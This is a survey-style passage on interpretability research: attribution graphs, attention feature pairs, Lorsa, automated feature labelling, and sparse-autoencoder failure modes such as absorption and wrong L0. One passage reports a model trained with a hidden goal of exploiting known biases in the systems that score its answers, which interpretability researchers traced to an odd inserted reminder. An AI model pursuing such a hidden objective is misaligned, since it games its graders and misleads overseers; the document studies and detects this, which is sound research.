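Anthropic's repair came four months later. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the fact that an attention score, before the softmax, is linear in the query position's activation and also in the key position's. Write each activation as a sum of features plus a remainder, and the score becomes a sum over pairs:

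$$s = x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j \left(v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \text{remainder terms}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ at the query position, $b_j$ is that of feature $j$ at the key position, and $v_i$ and $v_j$ are their directions. The remainder terms contain biases and reconstruction errors. Suppose a query-side feature has activation 2, a key-side feature has activation 3, and the bracketed weight is 0.5. The pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score, but would add nothing if either feature were inactive. With 100 active features at each position, a single head has 10,000 such pairs, so the researchers sort them by size and read the top of the list.

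The list explains a score but not the resulting attention, because the softmax makes each position's attention depend on the scores of all the others. With only two positions, a score of 3 gets 95% of the attention if the other score is 0, but only 12% if it is 5. To find out why a head attended to one word, an analyst may have to look at why it did not attend to the others, and the method doesn't yet pick out those comparisons automatically. Many models also use rotary embeddings, which adjust the score according to the distance between tokens. That information isn't in the residual stream, so the plain formula leaves it out.

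The analyst also has to know which attention heads carried a given edge. This is hard to compute in a graph of transcoder features, because an edge spanning several layers can pass through many chains of heads. With ten heads per layer, there are eleven routes through each layer (any one head, or straight along the residual stream), so there are 11⁵, or about 161,000, possible paths through five layers.

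Kamath and colleagues avoided the problem by training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer. Each edge then connects adjacent layers, so it can't pass through a chain of heads, although several heads in one layer may carry it in parallel. An edge's attention component is the sum of these heads' contributions.

In this solution, SAE features don't replace the MLP as transcoder features do, so attributions through MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only very close to the prompt in question. The researchers had tried two alternatives that kept features for attention layers, but errors accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

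On the Aunt Sally prompt, the new method found a mechanism in two stages:

- At the word "Sally", features for a first name interact with features on the preceding word for a title such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". The heads involved then copy over the information that this is the name of an aunt.
- At the second "Aunt", another small group of heads attends back to "Sally". Their scores depend on features for names in general and on features for the names of aunts and uncles.

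To test the second stage, the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys of the relevant heads. Haiku stopped predicting "Sally" and instead predicted generic names for aunts. The researchers had to intervene on between 3% and 10% of the model's heads to get this result. When they held the attention patterns of all other heads fixed, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many, which suggests that later heads normally compensate for earlier ones.

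The result largely confirms the standard account of induction, in which heads match identical tokens, but these heads also match by meaning. Both kinds of match occurred when the researchers changed the aunt's name to Mary Sue and ended the prompt with "Aunt Mary". Features for "Mary" interacted with features for the token after "Mary", and separately, features for the names of aunts and uncles interacted with each other.

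For the World War II question, the method supported the conjecture about correct-answer features. The heads that retrieve the letter B respond to those features on the key side to some extent in any context, and more strongly when query-side features indicate that a multiple-choice answer is due. Shifting the correct-answer features from option B to another option changed the model's answer.

The explanation of the attention doesn't fully cover how the correct-answer features arise. They seem to draw on features for 1945 as the end of the war and features for the event in the question. But Kamath and colleagues could not trace how these combined across tokens, because part of the computation was in error nodes, which the dictionary's features don't capture.

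In their most surprising case, the researchers asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow. They found no clear evidence for the obvious hypothesis, that Haiku retrieves the banana's colour and compares it with the one in the question. The features on "banana" that fed into the answer were fairly generic and did not differ meaningfully when the question said "red" instead.

The difference was in the attention heads. One group attended to "banana" when the colour fitted, and another when it didn't. Swapping a yellow feature for a red one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads behaved similarly when the question was whether 18 + 5 is 23, again with no clear sign that the model first computed the sum. Studying only the features on "banana" would have missed this explanation.

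### A study of 129 multiple-choice questions

The examples so far each cover a single prompt. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (November 2025) reports an attempt to explain one behaviour across a whole dataset of 129 questions, each with two answer options. Haiku answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy dropped to 48.1% when the researchers put a statement of harmful intent before each question.

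With two options, 48.1% is about what guessing would produce. The harmful framing therefore removed Haiku's tendency to favor the right answer. A deliberate policy of misleading the user would have made it give the wrong answer consistently. The researchers then considered three places where the right answer could have lost its advantage.

Of the three explanations considered, only interference with the attention itself fit the evidence. In 93% of cases, the correct-answer features were still more active on the right option than on the wrong one, which suggests the model usually still had information about which answer was correct. The heads that select answers often attended more to the wrong option, which doesn't fit the explanation that attention selected the right answer as usual and a later layer reversed it.

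The researchers attributed the scores to feature pairs and identified one query-side feature, which they named "refuse and redirect". In ordinary text, it is active where an assistant detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. It interacts negatively with key-side features for harmful content. In one answer-selecting head, this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average of 1,000 random feature pairs. Its interaction with the correct-answer features was negligible, so the harmful framing seems to lower the right option's score without affecting the features that mark it as right.

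Suppressing this one feature brought accuracy back to 93%. That alone would be weak evidence for the attention mechanism, since suppressing a refusal feature might restore the answers in many ways. The researchers found stronger evidence when they suppressed the feature only in the queries of some middle-layer heads, where it could act only through attention, and got the same accuracy.

If harm features on the right option kept the model from choosing it, suppressing them there should also restore the answer, but it did not do so consistently. Making the wrong option look more harmful did raise accuracy, to 81%. The researchers suggest that the model may assess harm in many layers and features at once. They also found that residual errors, the part of the activations that their features don't capture, interact with the "refuse and redirect" feature in ways they hadn't worked out. Anthropic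 asks readers to treat the work as preliminary, like results shared at a lab meeting.

An explanation that recovers 93% accuracy does not necessarily cover 93% of the computation. Kamath and colleagues don't give a coverage score for attention either. Their evidence is that interventions on selected prompts had the predicted effects.

### Replacing the attention heads

Pair attribution uses the model's attention heads as its units of analysis, and heads may be poor units for the same reason that neurons are. One head may take part in several unrelated operations, and one operation may be spread over several heads. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this attention superposition. When an operation is spread over several heads, the query-key pairs of any single head give only part of the explanation, mixed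 with interference from whatever else that head does.

Their remedy, Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), does for an attention layer what a transcoder does for an MLP. It learns to predict the layer's output from its input using thousands of small attention units, only a few of which are active on any token. Each unit writes in a single direction, so one number gives its activation:

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

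Here $A_{ij}$ is the unit's attention from token $i$ to token $j$, and $v_j$ is what it reads at token $j$. An analyst can therefore see how much each earlier token contributed.

For Llama 3.1 8B, Lorsa replaces the 32 attention heads in each layer with about 32,000 units, of which 128 are active per token. This takes eight times as many parameters as the original attention layer. About a quarter of the learned units were spread across several of the original heads. For example, one unit in the small model Pythia-160M handles induction for the word "you", and its work was split almost equally between two heads. In 24 layer-by-layer comparisons of automated interpretability, the units scored higher than SAE features in 6, lower in 3, and about the same in 15.

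Lorsa makes it easier to read what information moves between tokens, but it only partly simplifies the explanation of why it moves. Its queries and keys have as many dimensions as those in the original attention layer, because He and colleagues found that smaller ones reconstructed the layer much worse. Groups of units share queries and keys to limit the number of parameters. An analyst still needs pair attribution to explain where a unit attends.

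He's group, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, has since combined the two in "complete replacement models", which use transcoders for the MLPs and Lorsa for attention, with a list of the query-key feature pairs that contribute most to each unit. In April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (2026) that anyone could generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring features. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) applies the same kind of replacement to both the MLPs and the attention in the chess program Leela Chess Zero.

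"Complete" here means that every type of layer has a readable substitute, not that the substitutes reconstruct everything. Neither the April announcement nor Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, the page that introduces the tool, gives a replacement or completeness score. These scores would be especially useful here because replacing the attention layers adds reconstruction errors that an ordinary local replacement model avoids by leaving those layers intact. Similar errors led Kamath and colleagues to abandon their attention features.

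Two other approaches avoid a second dictionary. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the joint space of queries and keys into a few interpretable parts and attributes high attention scores to features that align within them. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* instead trains the model further to remove most of its attention connections.

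In one attribution graph from the sparse version of GPT-2, five attention heads accounted for 80% of the attribution that attention carried, compared with more than forty in the original model. Across ten graphs, the sparse model needed on average about a sixteenth as many query-key pairs as the original to reach 90%. These graphs are much easier to read, but they describe the retrained model, which may not work the same way as the original.

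None of this has become a standard part of the method, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes with frozen attention patterns.

### Features that matter because they are inactive

A model's answer can depend on a feature being off. Ameisen and colleagues discuss an example from their work on hallucination in Haiku, which has features that promote declining to answer. Features for familiar names suppress these "can't answer" features, so Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan. When the question is about the invented Michael Batkin, nothing suppresses them and Haiku says it doesn't know. A hallucination may occur when something suppresses these features even though the model lacks the answer, so explaining the hallucination means explaining why they were off.

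An attribution graph omits inactive features by default, so it doesn't show what kept them inactive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "can't answer" feature receives +5 from features for a question about a person and −5 from features for a familiar name. The total is 0, so the feature stays inactive and neither input appears in the graph. The graph for the question about Michael Jordan could therefore account for every active feature and still not explain why Haiku answered at all.

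An analyst who suspects that a particular inactive feature matters can add it to the graph by hand. Otherwise, the analyst has tens of millions of inactive features to consider, nearly all of them irrelevant. Ameisen and colleagues narrowed the search by comparing pairs of prompts, one with a familiar name and one with an unfamiliar name, and examining features that were active in at least one of the two. The "can't answer" features are active for Batkin, so they are candidates for what is missing from the graph for Jordan.

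Comparing a pair of prompts reveals only what differs between them, and the analyst must choose that contrast in advance. This is a drawback because much of the appeal of attribution graphs is that they can reveal a mechanism nobody was looking for. For example, the comparison misses a feature that some third factor suppresses in both prompts.

Ameisen and colleagues propose a more automatic search, which would switch off each active feature in turn and record which inactive ones come on. In the invented example, switching off the familiar-name feature would raise the total to 5 and reveal the suppressed feature. The search would miss that feature if two others were each strong enough to suppress it alone, because switching off either one would leave the other still suppressing it.

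### One calculation and the general rule

Even an attribution graph with no error nodes, fully explained attention and every relevant inactive feature would describe only one run of the model. It would be like an execution trace, which records the steps a program took on one input but not what the program would do on others. A graph for "57 + 39" can show which features combined to give 96, but it doesn't show how the model adds numbers in general.

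The graph covers one of the 10,000 ways to add two numbers between 0 and 99. In this sum, 7 + 9 carries a 1 into the tens. The graph may show how the model gets the right tens digit, but it can't show whether the model uses the same features for 52 + 34, where nothing carries.

A unit's general role becomes clear only from its behaviour on many inputs. In Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues found that three Lorsa units bring the first number of "36 + 62" to the final position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. A trace of this prompt would show three units active on "36", but the researchers identified the conditions by testing the units on other numbers. The conditions also suggest how the model might represent numbers that the researchers never traced.

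Ameisen and colleagues looked for the general rule more directly, in the connections between features that hold on every prompt, which they call global weights. This worked for small-number addition, where the lookup features they found respond to particular combinations of digits. Elsewhere, the global weights were often harder to interpret than individual graphs. Because millions of features share a limited number of dimensions, almost any two have a nonzero weight between them, even if they are never active together and so never affect each other.

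An obvious filter, keeping only connections between features that are often active at the same time, would discard the connection through which a familiar name suppresses the "can't answer" feature. This is because a feature that reliably suppresses another is never active alongside it.

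## How much expert time one prompt takes

Time is the most practical limit Anthropic named. Its summary said that an expert needs a few hours to understand one graph, even for a prompt of tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues give figures that sound lower. They write that the key mechanisms can stand out to a trained eye in under ten minutes, and that the overall picture is usually clear within one or two hours.

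The figures are compatible if they cover different amounts of work. Ten minutes may be enough to spot a promising path. Working out the main groups of features and how they connect takes an hour or two, and the experiments that check the interpretation add more time. Lindsey and colleagues also limit their estimate to cases where the method works.

All of these estimates are researchers' impressions of their own work, given without a count of prompts or analysts. Later papers repeat them, so the agreement between these papers is not independent evidence. Patel and colleagues take their figure of one to two hours from Lindsey and colleagues. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, cite about two hours from a recorded panel that included Lindsey and Ameisen.

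Failed attempts add to the analysis time. If one prompt in four gives satisfying insight, each success comes with three failures on average. An analyst who abandons each failure after ten minutes and spends an hour and a half on the success needs two hours in total. One who spends an hour and a half on every prompt needs six. Both totals leave out the checking and assume the analyst already knows the graph interface, which takes a while to learn.

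The estimates also assume that a feature dictionary already exists. Training one takes computing time, but a lab does this only once per model. An expert has to spend time reading each graph, and more time confirming each claim they want to rely on.

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 would take about 3,844 hours on one H100 chip, compared with 210 hours for a smaller CLT on the 2-billion-parameter version. Storage can also be a problem. Shabalin, Piotrowski and colleagues report in *The Circuits Research Landscape* that saving a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's activations at every layer for a billion tokens takes more than 130 terabytes, so most researchers train from a small buffer that they keep refilling.

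The compute used to train a dictionary is shared across all the graphs made with it. If people made 1,000 graphs with the larger Gemma dictionary, each graph's share of the training would be about four chip-hours. Public dictionaries already get heavy use. In the same collection, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. Sharing a dictionary doesn't similarly reduce the time spent reading each graph, because each new graph needs its own analysis.

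### Where the hours go

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. At 30 seconds per feature and one second per edge, an analyst would need 100 minutes to check 200 features and another five and a half hours to check 20,000 edges. Instead, analysts often start at the output and work backwards along the strongest edges, looking up features as they reach them.

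A feature is quick to label if it responds to one particular word, as many early-layer features do, or promotes one particular word, as many late-layer features do. Features in the middle layers tend to be more abstract. To label one, the analyst may also have to look at the features connected to it, whose labels may be just as uncertain.

Careful reading still produces labels that are too coarse. The example texts show what a feature's strongest activations have in common, but not exactly where the feature stops responding. When Ameisen and colleagues checked their addition labels against plots covering every problem, they found they had trouble distinguishing features for rough magnitudes at different scales. They had also confused features that respond to only a few inputs with features that merely seemed to, because those inputs were common in the example texts.

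Nobody can make such a plot for refusals, because nobody can list every request a model might refuse. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that features grouped under one label, such as "harmful request", have different functions at different depths of the model.

Next, the analyst groups the labelled features into supernodes. Features in a group should generally promote one another and push later features in the same direction. But a feature may belong in a group because of only one of its meanings. In a graph about Michael Jordan, the researchers put a feature in the Jordan group even though it responds more strongly to the word "synergy". The researchers tried to automate the grouping by clustering features according to the directions they write or their connections in the graph, but no automatic method produced all the groupings they needed.

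Some of the sorting is easy. The same feature often appears as a separate node at many nearby tokens, usually with similar connections, so the analyst can merge the copies. The analyst also has to recognise and set aside routine features, such as those that raise the probability of any number as the answer to a sum.

To check the result, the analyst decides which groups to change, how strongly and at which layers, and uses the graph to predict what will happen. Although rerunning the model is easy, it takes thought to design a test that could show the interpretation is wrong.

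None of these papers reports how long each step takes. Labelling and grouping probably take the most time. Ameisen and colleagues call the manual grouping labour-intensive, and Patel and colleagues attribute all of the one to two hours to annotating the graph. Most attempts at automation have therefore started with labelling and grouping.

### From one token to a long answer

An attribution graph explains one output token. At an hour and a half per graph, reading a graph for every token of a 1,000-token answer would take 1,500 hours, or about 37 forty-hour weeks.

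This calculation assumes that every graph is readable, that the analyst reads each one from scratch, and that graphs late in the answer take no longer than early ones. The last assumption is optimistic, because the number of active features grows with the length of the text. With 235 active features per token, as in the largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 20-token prompt has about 4,700 active features and a 1,000-token text has about 235,000. Pruning can keep the displayed graph small, but it has to discard far more features from the longer text.

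Tracing only the tokens that matter saves the most time. Lindsey and colleagues did this with a model whose training had given it a hidden goal of satisfying known biases in the systems that score AI answers. When asked about law schools, the model gave a list and then abruptly reminded the user to call 911 if they witnessed a crime. The researchers traced the first word after the change of subject. The graph showed that features for the biases combined with features about law to produce the reminder.

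One graph was enough because the strange sentence was easy to spot. An auditor who suspects a problem but sees nothing odd in the text doesn't know which token to graph.

A single graph can also explain more than the token it was made for. When the researchers traced the word "rabbit" at the end of a line of verse, they found that the model had already activated "rabbit" and "habit" as possible rhymes at the line break before it. Further experiments showed that this planning also affected the words in between.

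Graphs for neighbouring tokens share many features, so a label written for one graph can be reused in the next. If the first graph takes an hour and a half and each later one takes ten minutes, the 1,000 tokens would take 168 hours, about a month of full-time work.

Studying a whole type of problem at once would save more time. Reading a separate graph for each of the 10,000 two-digit additions would take 15,000 hours. Ameisen and colleagues could instead study the global weights among the 2,931 features that are prominent on these problems in 18L, but global weights are usually harder to interpret outside such a tidy domain. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen suggest automatically merging the graphs of many prompts as future work.

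### Letting a language model label and group the features

Patel and colleagues tested perhaps the simplest form of automation. For each feature in the pruned graph, GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, reads five example texts and the output tokens the feature promotes or suppresses, then writes a short description. It then sorts the descriptions in three passes. The first groups the 50 most influential features, the second assigns the rest in batches of 50, and the third merges, renames or drops groups. The model gets no information about how the features are connected, or at which layer and token each one is active.

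Labelling a graph this way costs about $0.05 for 40 to 80 features and about $0.60 for 585. At the higher price, labelling the graphs for a 1,000-token answer would cost about $600, far less than paying an expert for 1,500 hours. Whether the result matches an expert's analysis depends on the quality of the groups.

The researchers compared their groups with human ones on 15 graphs from the circuit-tracer library. They used two tests, both scored by a language model:

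- In the feature test, the scoring model sees a description of a group and ten feature descriptions, and has to pick the one that belongs to the group. It was right 66.6% of the time for human groups and 81–83% for automatic groups of similar size.
- In the text test, it sees ten text excerpts and has to pick the five that activate features in the group. It scored about 82% for both.

Guessing would give 10% on the first test and 50% on the second. The feature test's design probably explains part of the automatic groups' lead on it. The pipeline sorts features by their written descriptions, and the test checks whether those descriptions fit together. A person may have grouped two features because they affect the answer in the same way, even though their descriptions differ. The lead disappears on the text test, which depends less on the descriptions.

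The descriptions are imperfect. The scoring model picked the right description out of ten 80% of the time when shown the evidence for one feature. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* says that automatic labels save the user from reading a feature's examples but are often inaccurate.

On 100 questions about capitals, the pipeline found the group of features for the unstated state or country in 97 graphs. Suppressing these groups lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling their activity raised it. But the researchers knew in advance which group to look for, while in their other experiment they searched for mechanisms that nobody had predicted.

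The researchers traced 1,000 sentence fragments from Wikipedia, had the pipeline annotate every graph, and asked GPT-5.4 to rate each one for signs of interesting computation, such as a hidden intermediate step. This left ten graphs for human review, and the researchers judged two of them interesting. In one, the fragment described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and the model's next word was "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, and when the researchers let the model continue, it wrote about a fork of the Flathead River.

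Annotating all 1,000 graphs at $0.05 each would cost about $50, which makes it practical to screen far more graphs than anyone could read. But the researchers don't report checking the 990 rejected graphs, so the search gives no estimate of how many interesting mechanisms it missed.

### Good scores for uninformative labels

Arithmetic is a harder test of the labels because researchers already know something about the mechanism. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one pathway estimates the size of a sum while another computes its last digit. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 addition problems in Gemma 2 2B and had a language model classify the 1,885 group names it produced. It found that 65% named visible parts of the prompt, such as a digit or the plus sign, and another 29% referred to numbers in the output. Twelve names, less than 1%, described an arithmetic mechanism.

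The groups still passed the tests, scoring 87% on the feature test and 70% on the text test across 20 of the arithmetic graphs. A group called "year digits" can score well because its features respond to the digits of years. That label accurately describes the example texts but doesn't explain how the model adds 60 and 90.

Some of the missing mechanism may be absent from Gemma's features, since Gemma is a different model from Haiku and has a different dictionary. But the pipeline also gave GPT-5 mini just five excerpts per feature, without the plots that had let Ameisen and colleagues correct their labels. A stronger language model might write better labels, but it couldn't recover a distinction that the excerpts don't contain.

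### Grouping features by what they do

Two other methods give the labeller more evidence. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, describe each unit in a graph by where its activity comes from and what it does to the output. They worked with the model's own neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, but the calculation applies to dictionary features too. For a unit with activation $a$, the two profiles on a prompt are

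$$\text{in}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial a}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{out}_j = a\,\frac{\partial\, \text{logit}_j}{\partial a}$$

The first gives the contribution of each input token $x_i$ to the unit's activation, and the second gives the unit's contribution to the score of each likely next token. These profiles include effects across long stretches of text. Arora and colleagues found that, beyond the first three layers, the eight tokens before a neuron's peak were increasingly insufficient to explain why it was active.

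To compare two units, the method measures the cosine similarity of their input profiles, $p$, and of their output profiles, $q$. It sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean:

$$s = \frac{2pq}{p+q}$$

If two units respond to the same words ($p = 0.9$) but have mostly different effects ($q = 0.1$), the harmonic mean gives a similarity of 0.18, while an ordinary average would give 0.5. If they push the output in opposite directions, $q$ and $s$ are both zero. The method averages these similarities over all the prompts on which both units appear and uses the results to cluster the units. On the questions about capitals, with 16 clusters, 0.1% of the pairs within a cluster had entirely opposite effects, compared with 14.4% for k-means, a standard clustering method. The researchers still choose the number of clusters by hand.

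A language model then writes several descriptions of each cluster, and another model uses each one to predict the cluster's profiles. The description that gives the best predictions becomes the label. On eight hand-made groups from the Dallas question, the automatic descriptions of inputs did about as well as an expert's, with average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78. For outputs they did better, with 0.81 against 0.65. The method picked the best of 20 attempts using the same score, which probably explains some of the difference. For the inputs of "say Austin", the expert's description did better, with 0.67 against 0.44.

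Birardi and Paulo's probe prompting instead tests each feature on new sentences. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five related sentences, such as "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas". The program records where each feature is most active in every sentence and uses fixed rules to assign it one of four roles: detecting a particular word, responding to a concept, tracking a relationship across the sentence or promoting an upcoming word.

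On the Dallas prompt, one feature was most active on "is", so it looked like a detector for that verb. In the new sentences, it was active on "the", "as" and other function words, often just before "capital". Under the rules, its label was therefore "say capital", which could not have been determined from the original prompt alone.

The method put 458 of the 1,182 features in the Dallas graph into eight groups. The grouped graph scores 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement when everything outside the groups is counted as error. The public hand-made version, with about 20 features, scores 0.70 and 0.30. The automatic version covers more of the graph but uses more than twenty times as many features.

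Processing one prompt, from generating the graph to forming the groups, takes 14 to 24 minutes on one modest graphics chip. At that rate, 1,000 short prompts would take roughly 230 to 400 hours of machine time. The rules need little human attention once someone has set their thresholds, but Birardi and Paulo tuned those thresholds on pilot graphs and did not measure how much the results depend on them.

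### Confirming the labels

Even when labels take little effort to produce, the analyst still has to check them. Birardi and Paulo automated one kind of check in 44,596 interventions. For a pair such as Indiana and Minnesota, they suppressed the feature groups for Indiana, its city and its capital, amplified the corresponding groups for Minnesota, and tested whether the model switched to Minnesota's capital. They compared the results with those from changing the same number of randomly chosen features at the same layers.

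| What the prompt asks for | Pairs | Successful swaps, labelled groups | Successful swaps, random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book a character appears in | 90 | 77.8% | 0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The labelled groups also did better than the features with the greatest influence in the graph, so the effect doesn't come only from changing important features. For swaps to Texas, the automatic groups succeeded from 40 of the other 49 states, about the same as the 38 for hand-made groups. Both tests used automatic groups for the starting state, because no hand-made ones existed.

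These success rates come from a lenient test. A swap counts as a success if any of seven combinations of groups works, and the program searches for a suitable strength when the default fails. Changing all three groups together, which is the default, was the best option for only 15% of the state pairs. The random features got the same search, so the comparison with them is fair. But the researchers could not predict from the graph which combination would work. All four sets of prompts also use the same simple kind of two-step question.

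Arora and colleagues checked their clusters on a more open-ended problem, a prompt that sometimes leads Llama to give dangerous medical advice. The user complains of ridiculous advice, has five pills left over and is in a rush. In 28% of 50 responses, the unmodified model gave harmful advice. The researchers then switched off or doubled the activity of each cluster:

| Automatic label | Harmful advice with the cluster off | Harmful advice with the cluster doubled |
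|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The method found groups with large effects, and "pills safety redirect" behaved as its label suggests. Two other labels are misleading. Switching off "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful advice, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled its rate, the opposite of what each label suggests. Arora and colleagues concluded that "urgent medication reminders" seems to help the model follow instructions in general.

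Large changes can also damage the model in ways unrelated to the label. Turning off the "pills safety redirect" cluster raised the share of incoherent responses from 5% to 21%. To learn what a cluster does, an analyst therefore has to read the responses as well as count the harmful ones.

Swaps between states are easy to automate because every state has a known capital, so the program has a definite answer to look for. The river features in the Wikipedia search have no such answer, so someone has to decide what result would show that the model was planning to name a river. Birardi and Paulo propose, as future work, giving part of this job to an AI agent that would run a limited number of experiments and choose each intervention based on the last result.

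## How the sparsity objective shapes features

The sparsity penalty keeps explanations short, but it also influences which features the dictionary learns. It sometimes favours features that split or combine the model's concepts in ways the model does not, so a feature can have an accurate label and still not be a unit that the model uses.

### Features that are too specific

Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single general feature. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) give the example of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B that has one feature for tokens starting with a capital L and another for tokens starting with a lowercase l, rather than a single feature for both. They consider this mostly harmless, because an analyst can easily find both features and may prefer the finer division.

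Splitting is a bigger problem when a feature splits into many pieces. Ameisen and colleagues came up with twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve, but each feature was active on only some of them. Features also became less general as the cross-layer transcoder grew.

One direction in the model's final residual stream raises the logit for "during" in any context. The dictionary's features are more specific, but each may still represent something real, such as a type of sentence in which "during" is likely to come next.

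Grouping the narrow features into a supernode repairs the graph for one prompt, but another prompt may activate different members of the same family. This makes it hard to tell whether two graphs show the same mechanism. A smaller dictionary would have more general features, but it would also capture less of the computation.

### General features with holes

Feature absorption is a more serious fault, because it makes a feature's apparent meaning wrong in some cases. It arises when one concept always implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal" in an example from *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs. The sparsity penalty favours a "pig" feature that also carries the mammal direction, so the "mammal" feature stays off on the word "pig", where a person would expect it to be active.

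The saving is easy to calculate. Suppose 25% of tokens have a general property $g$, and 5% also have a specific property $s$, which never occurs without $g$. Let the two directions be perpendicular and of length 1. A dictionary with two features can reconstruct every token perfectly in two ways:

| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| What the general feature writes | $g$ | $g$ |
| What the specific feature writes | $s$ | $g + s$ |
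| Active on a token with both properties | 2 | 1 |
| General feature active on | 25% of tokens | 20% of tokens |
| Average number active per token | 0.30 | 0.25 |

If the penalty is $\lambda$ per active feature, absorption lowers the penalty on a token with both properties from $2\lambda$ to $\lambda$, with no loss of accuracy. The general feature then fails to activate on a fifth of the tokens it should activate on. Some SAEs instead penalize the sum of the activations, with every decoder vector fixed at length 1. Absorption lowers this penalty too, because one activation of √2 ≈ 1.41 replaces two activations of 1.

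Absorption depends on $s$ occurring only with $g$. Otherwise, a feature that always wrote $g + s$ would sometimes add $g$ where it didn't belong. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a small artificial setting with the same frequencies. An SAE recovered all four known features when they occurred independently. When one occurred only alongside another, the SAE learned the absorbed solution for that pair and recovered the other two correctly.

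Absorption also appears in an SAE trained on a real model, Gemma 2. The SAE, from Google DeepMind's open collection Gemma Scope, has a feature that seems to mean "starts with S". It is active on most such words but not on "short", which activates a feature of its own. The "short" feature points only slightly in the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as much as the main feature. But it is about five times as active on this word, so it contributes a similar amount in that direction.

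To test whether the model relied on this contribution, the researchers asked it for the first letter of "short". Switching off the "short" feature had a far larger effect on the answer than switching off any other feature. After they removed the "starts with S" component from that feature, switching it off had almost no effect.

An attribution graph could therefore show a difference between two prompts even though the same direction carries the spelling information in both. For most words beginning with S, the graph would show a general spelling feature leading to the answer, but for "short" it would show a feature for that one word, as if the model had memorised its spelling separately.

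Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure is conservative, since it counts only cases in which the general feature is completely off and one other feature clearly takes its place. The measure also doesn't work in Gemma's later layers, where attention has already moved the spelling information to another token.

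### The wrong number of active features

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that setting L0 incorrectly makes the features wrong. Researchers usually treat L0 as a matter of preference, a trade-off between shorter explanations and better reconstruction.

Suppose a dictionary can activate only one feature per input, and property B is present on 80% of the inputs that have property A. As before, each property contributes a perpendicular vector of length 1. On inputs with A, a correct feature for A leaves a squared error of 1 whenever B is present, or 0.8 on average. If the feature also includes 0.8 of B's vector, the average error falls to 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. Training therefore favors a feature that mixes A with most of B, even though they are distinct properties.

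Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed the effect of L0 using artificial data made from 50 known features, 11 of them active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered them all. With an L0 of 5, every learned feature was a mixture, yet the SAE's squared error was 2.73, lower than the correct dictionary's 4.88 at the same L0. A researcher who chose between these dictionaries by reconstruction error would reject the correct one. With an L0 of 18, some features were mixed, but many were still correct.

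The problem can occur even when an SAE starts with the correct features. In a smaller experiment where two features were active on average, training such an SAE with an L0 of 1.8 moved it away from the correct features.

Features also mix concepts that rarely occur together, but with the opposite sign. For example, a feature for French poetry might acquire a negative component of Harry Potter. Strengthening that feature in an experiment would then also push the model away from Harry Potter, which a researcher would not expect from the feature's label.

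Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so the evidence from language models is indirect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured the overlap between feature directions, which increases when features are mixed. In SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3.2 1B, overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. The features also performed best near that L0 on a set of more than 100 classification tasks. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The figure of 200 is for a single layer's activations, so it isn't a target for CLTs.

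A higher L0 has drawbacks besides longer explanations. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether features in GPT-2 stayed active when a text was paraphrased. It used TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ highest-scoring features on each input. As $k$ rose from 32 to 128, the chance that a rare feature stayed active after a paraphrase fell from 64.5% to 49.7%, while reconstruction improved. Dictionary size made little difference.

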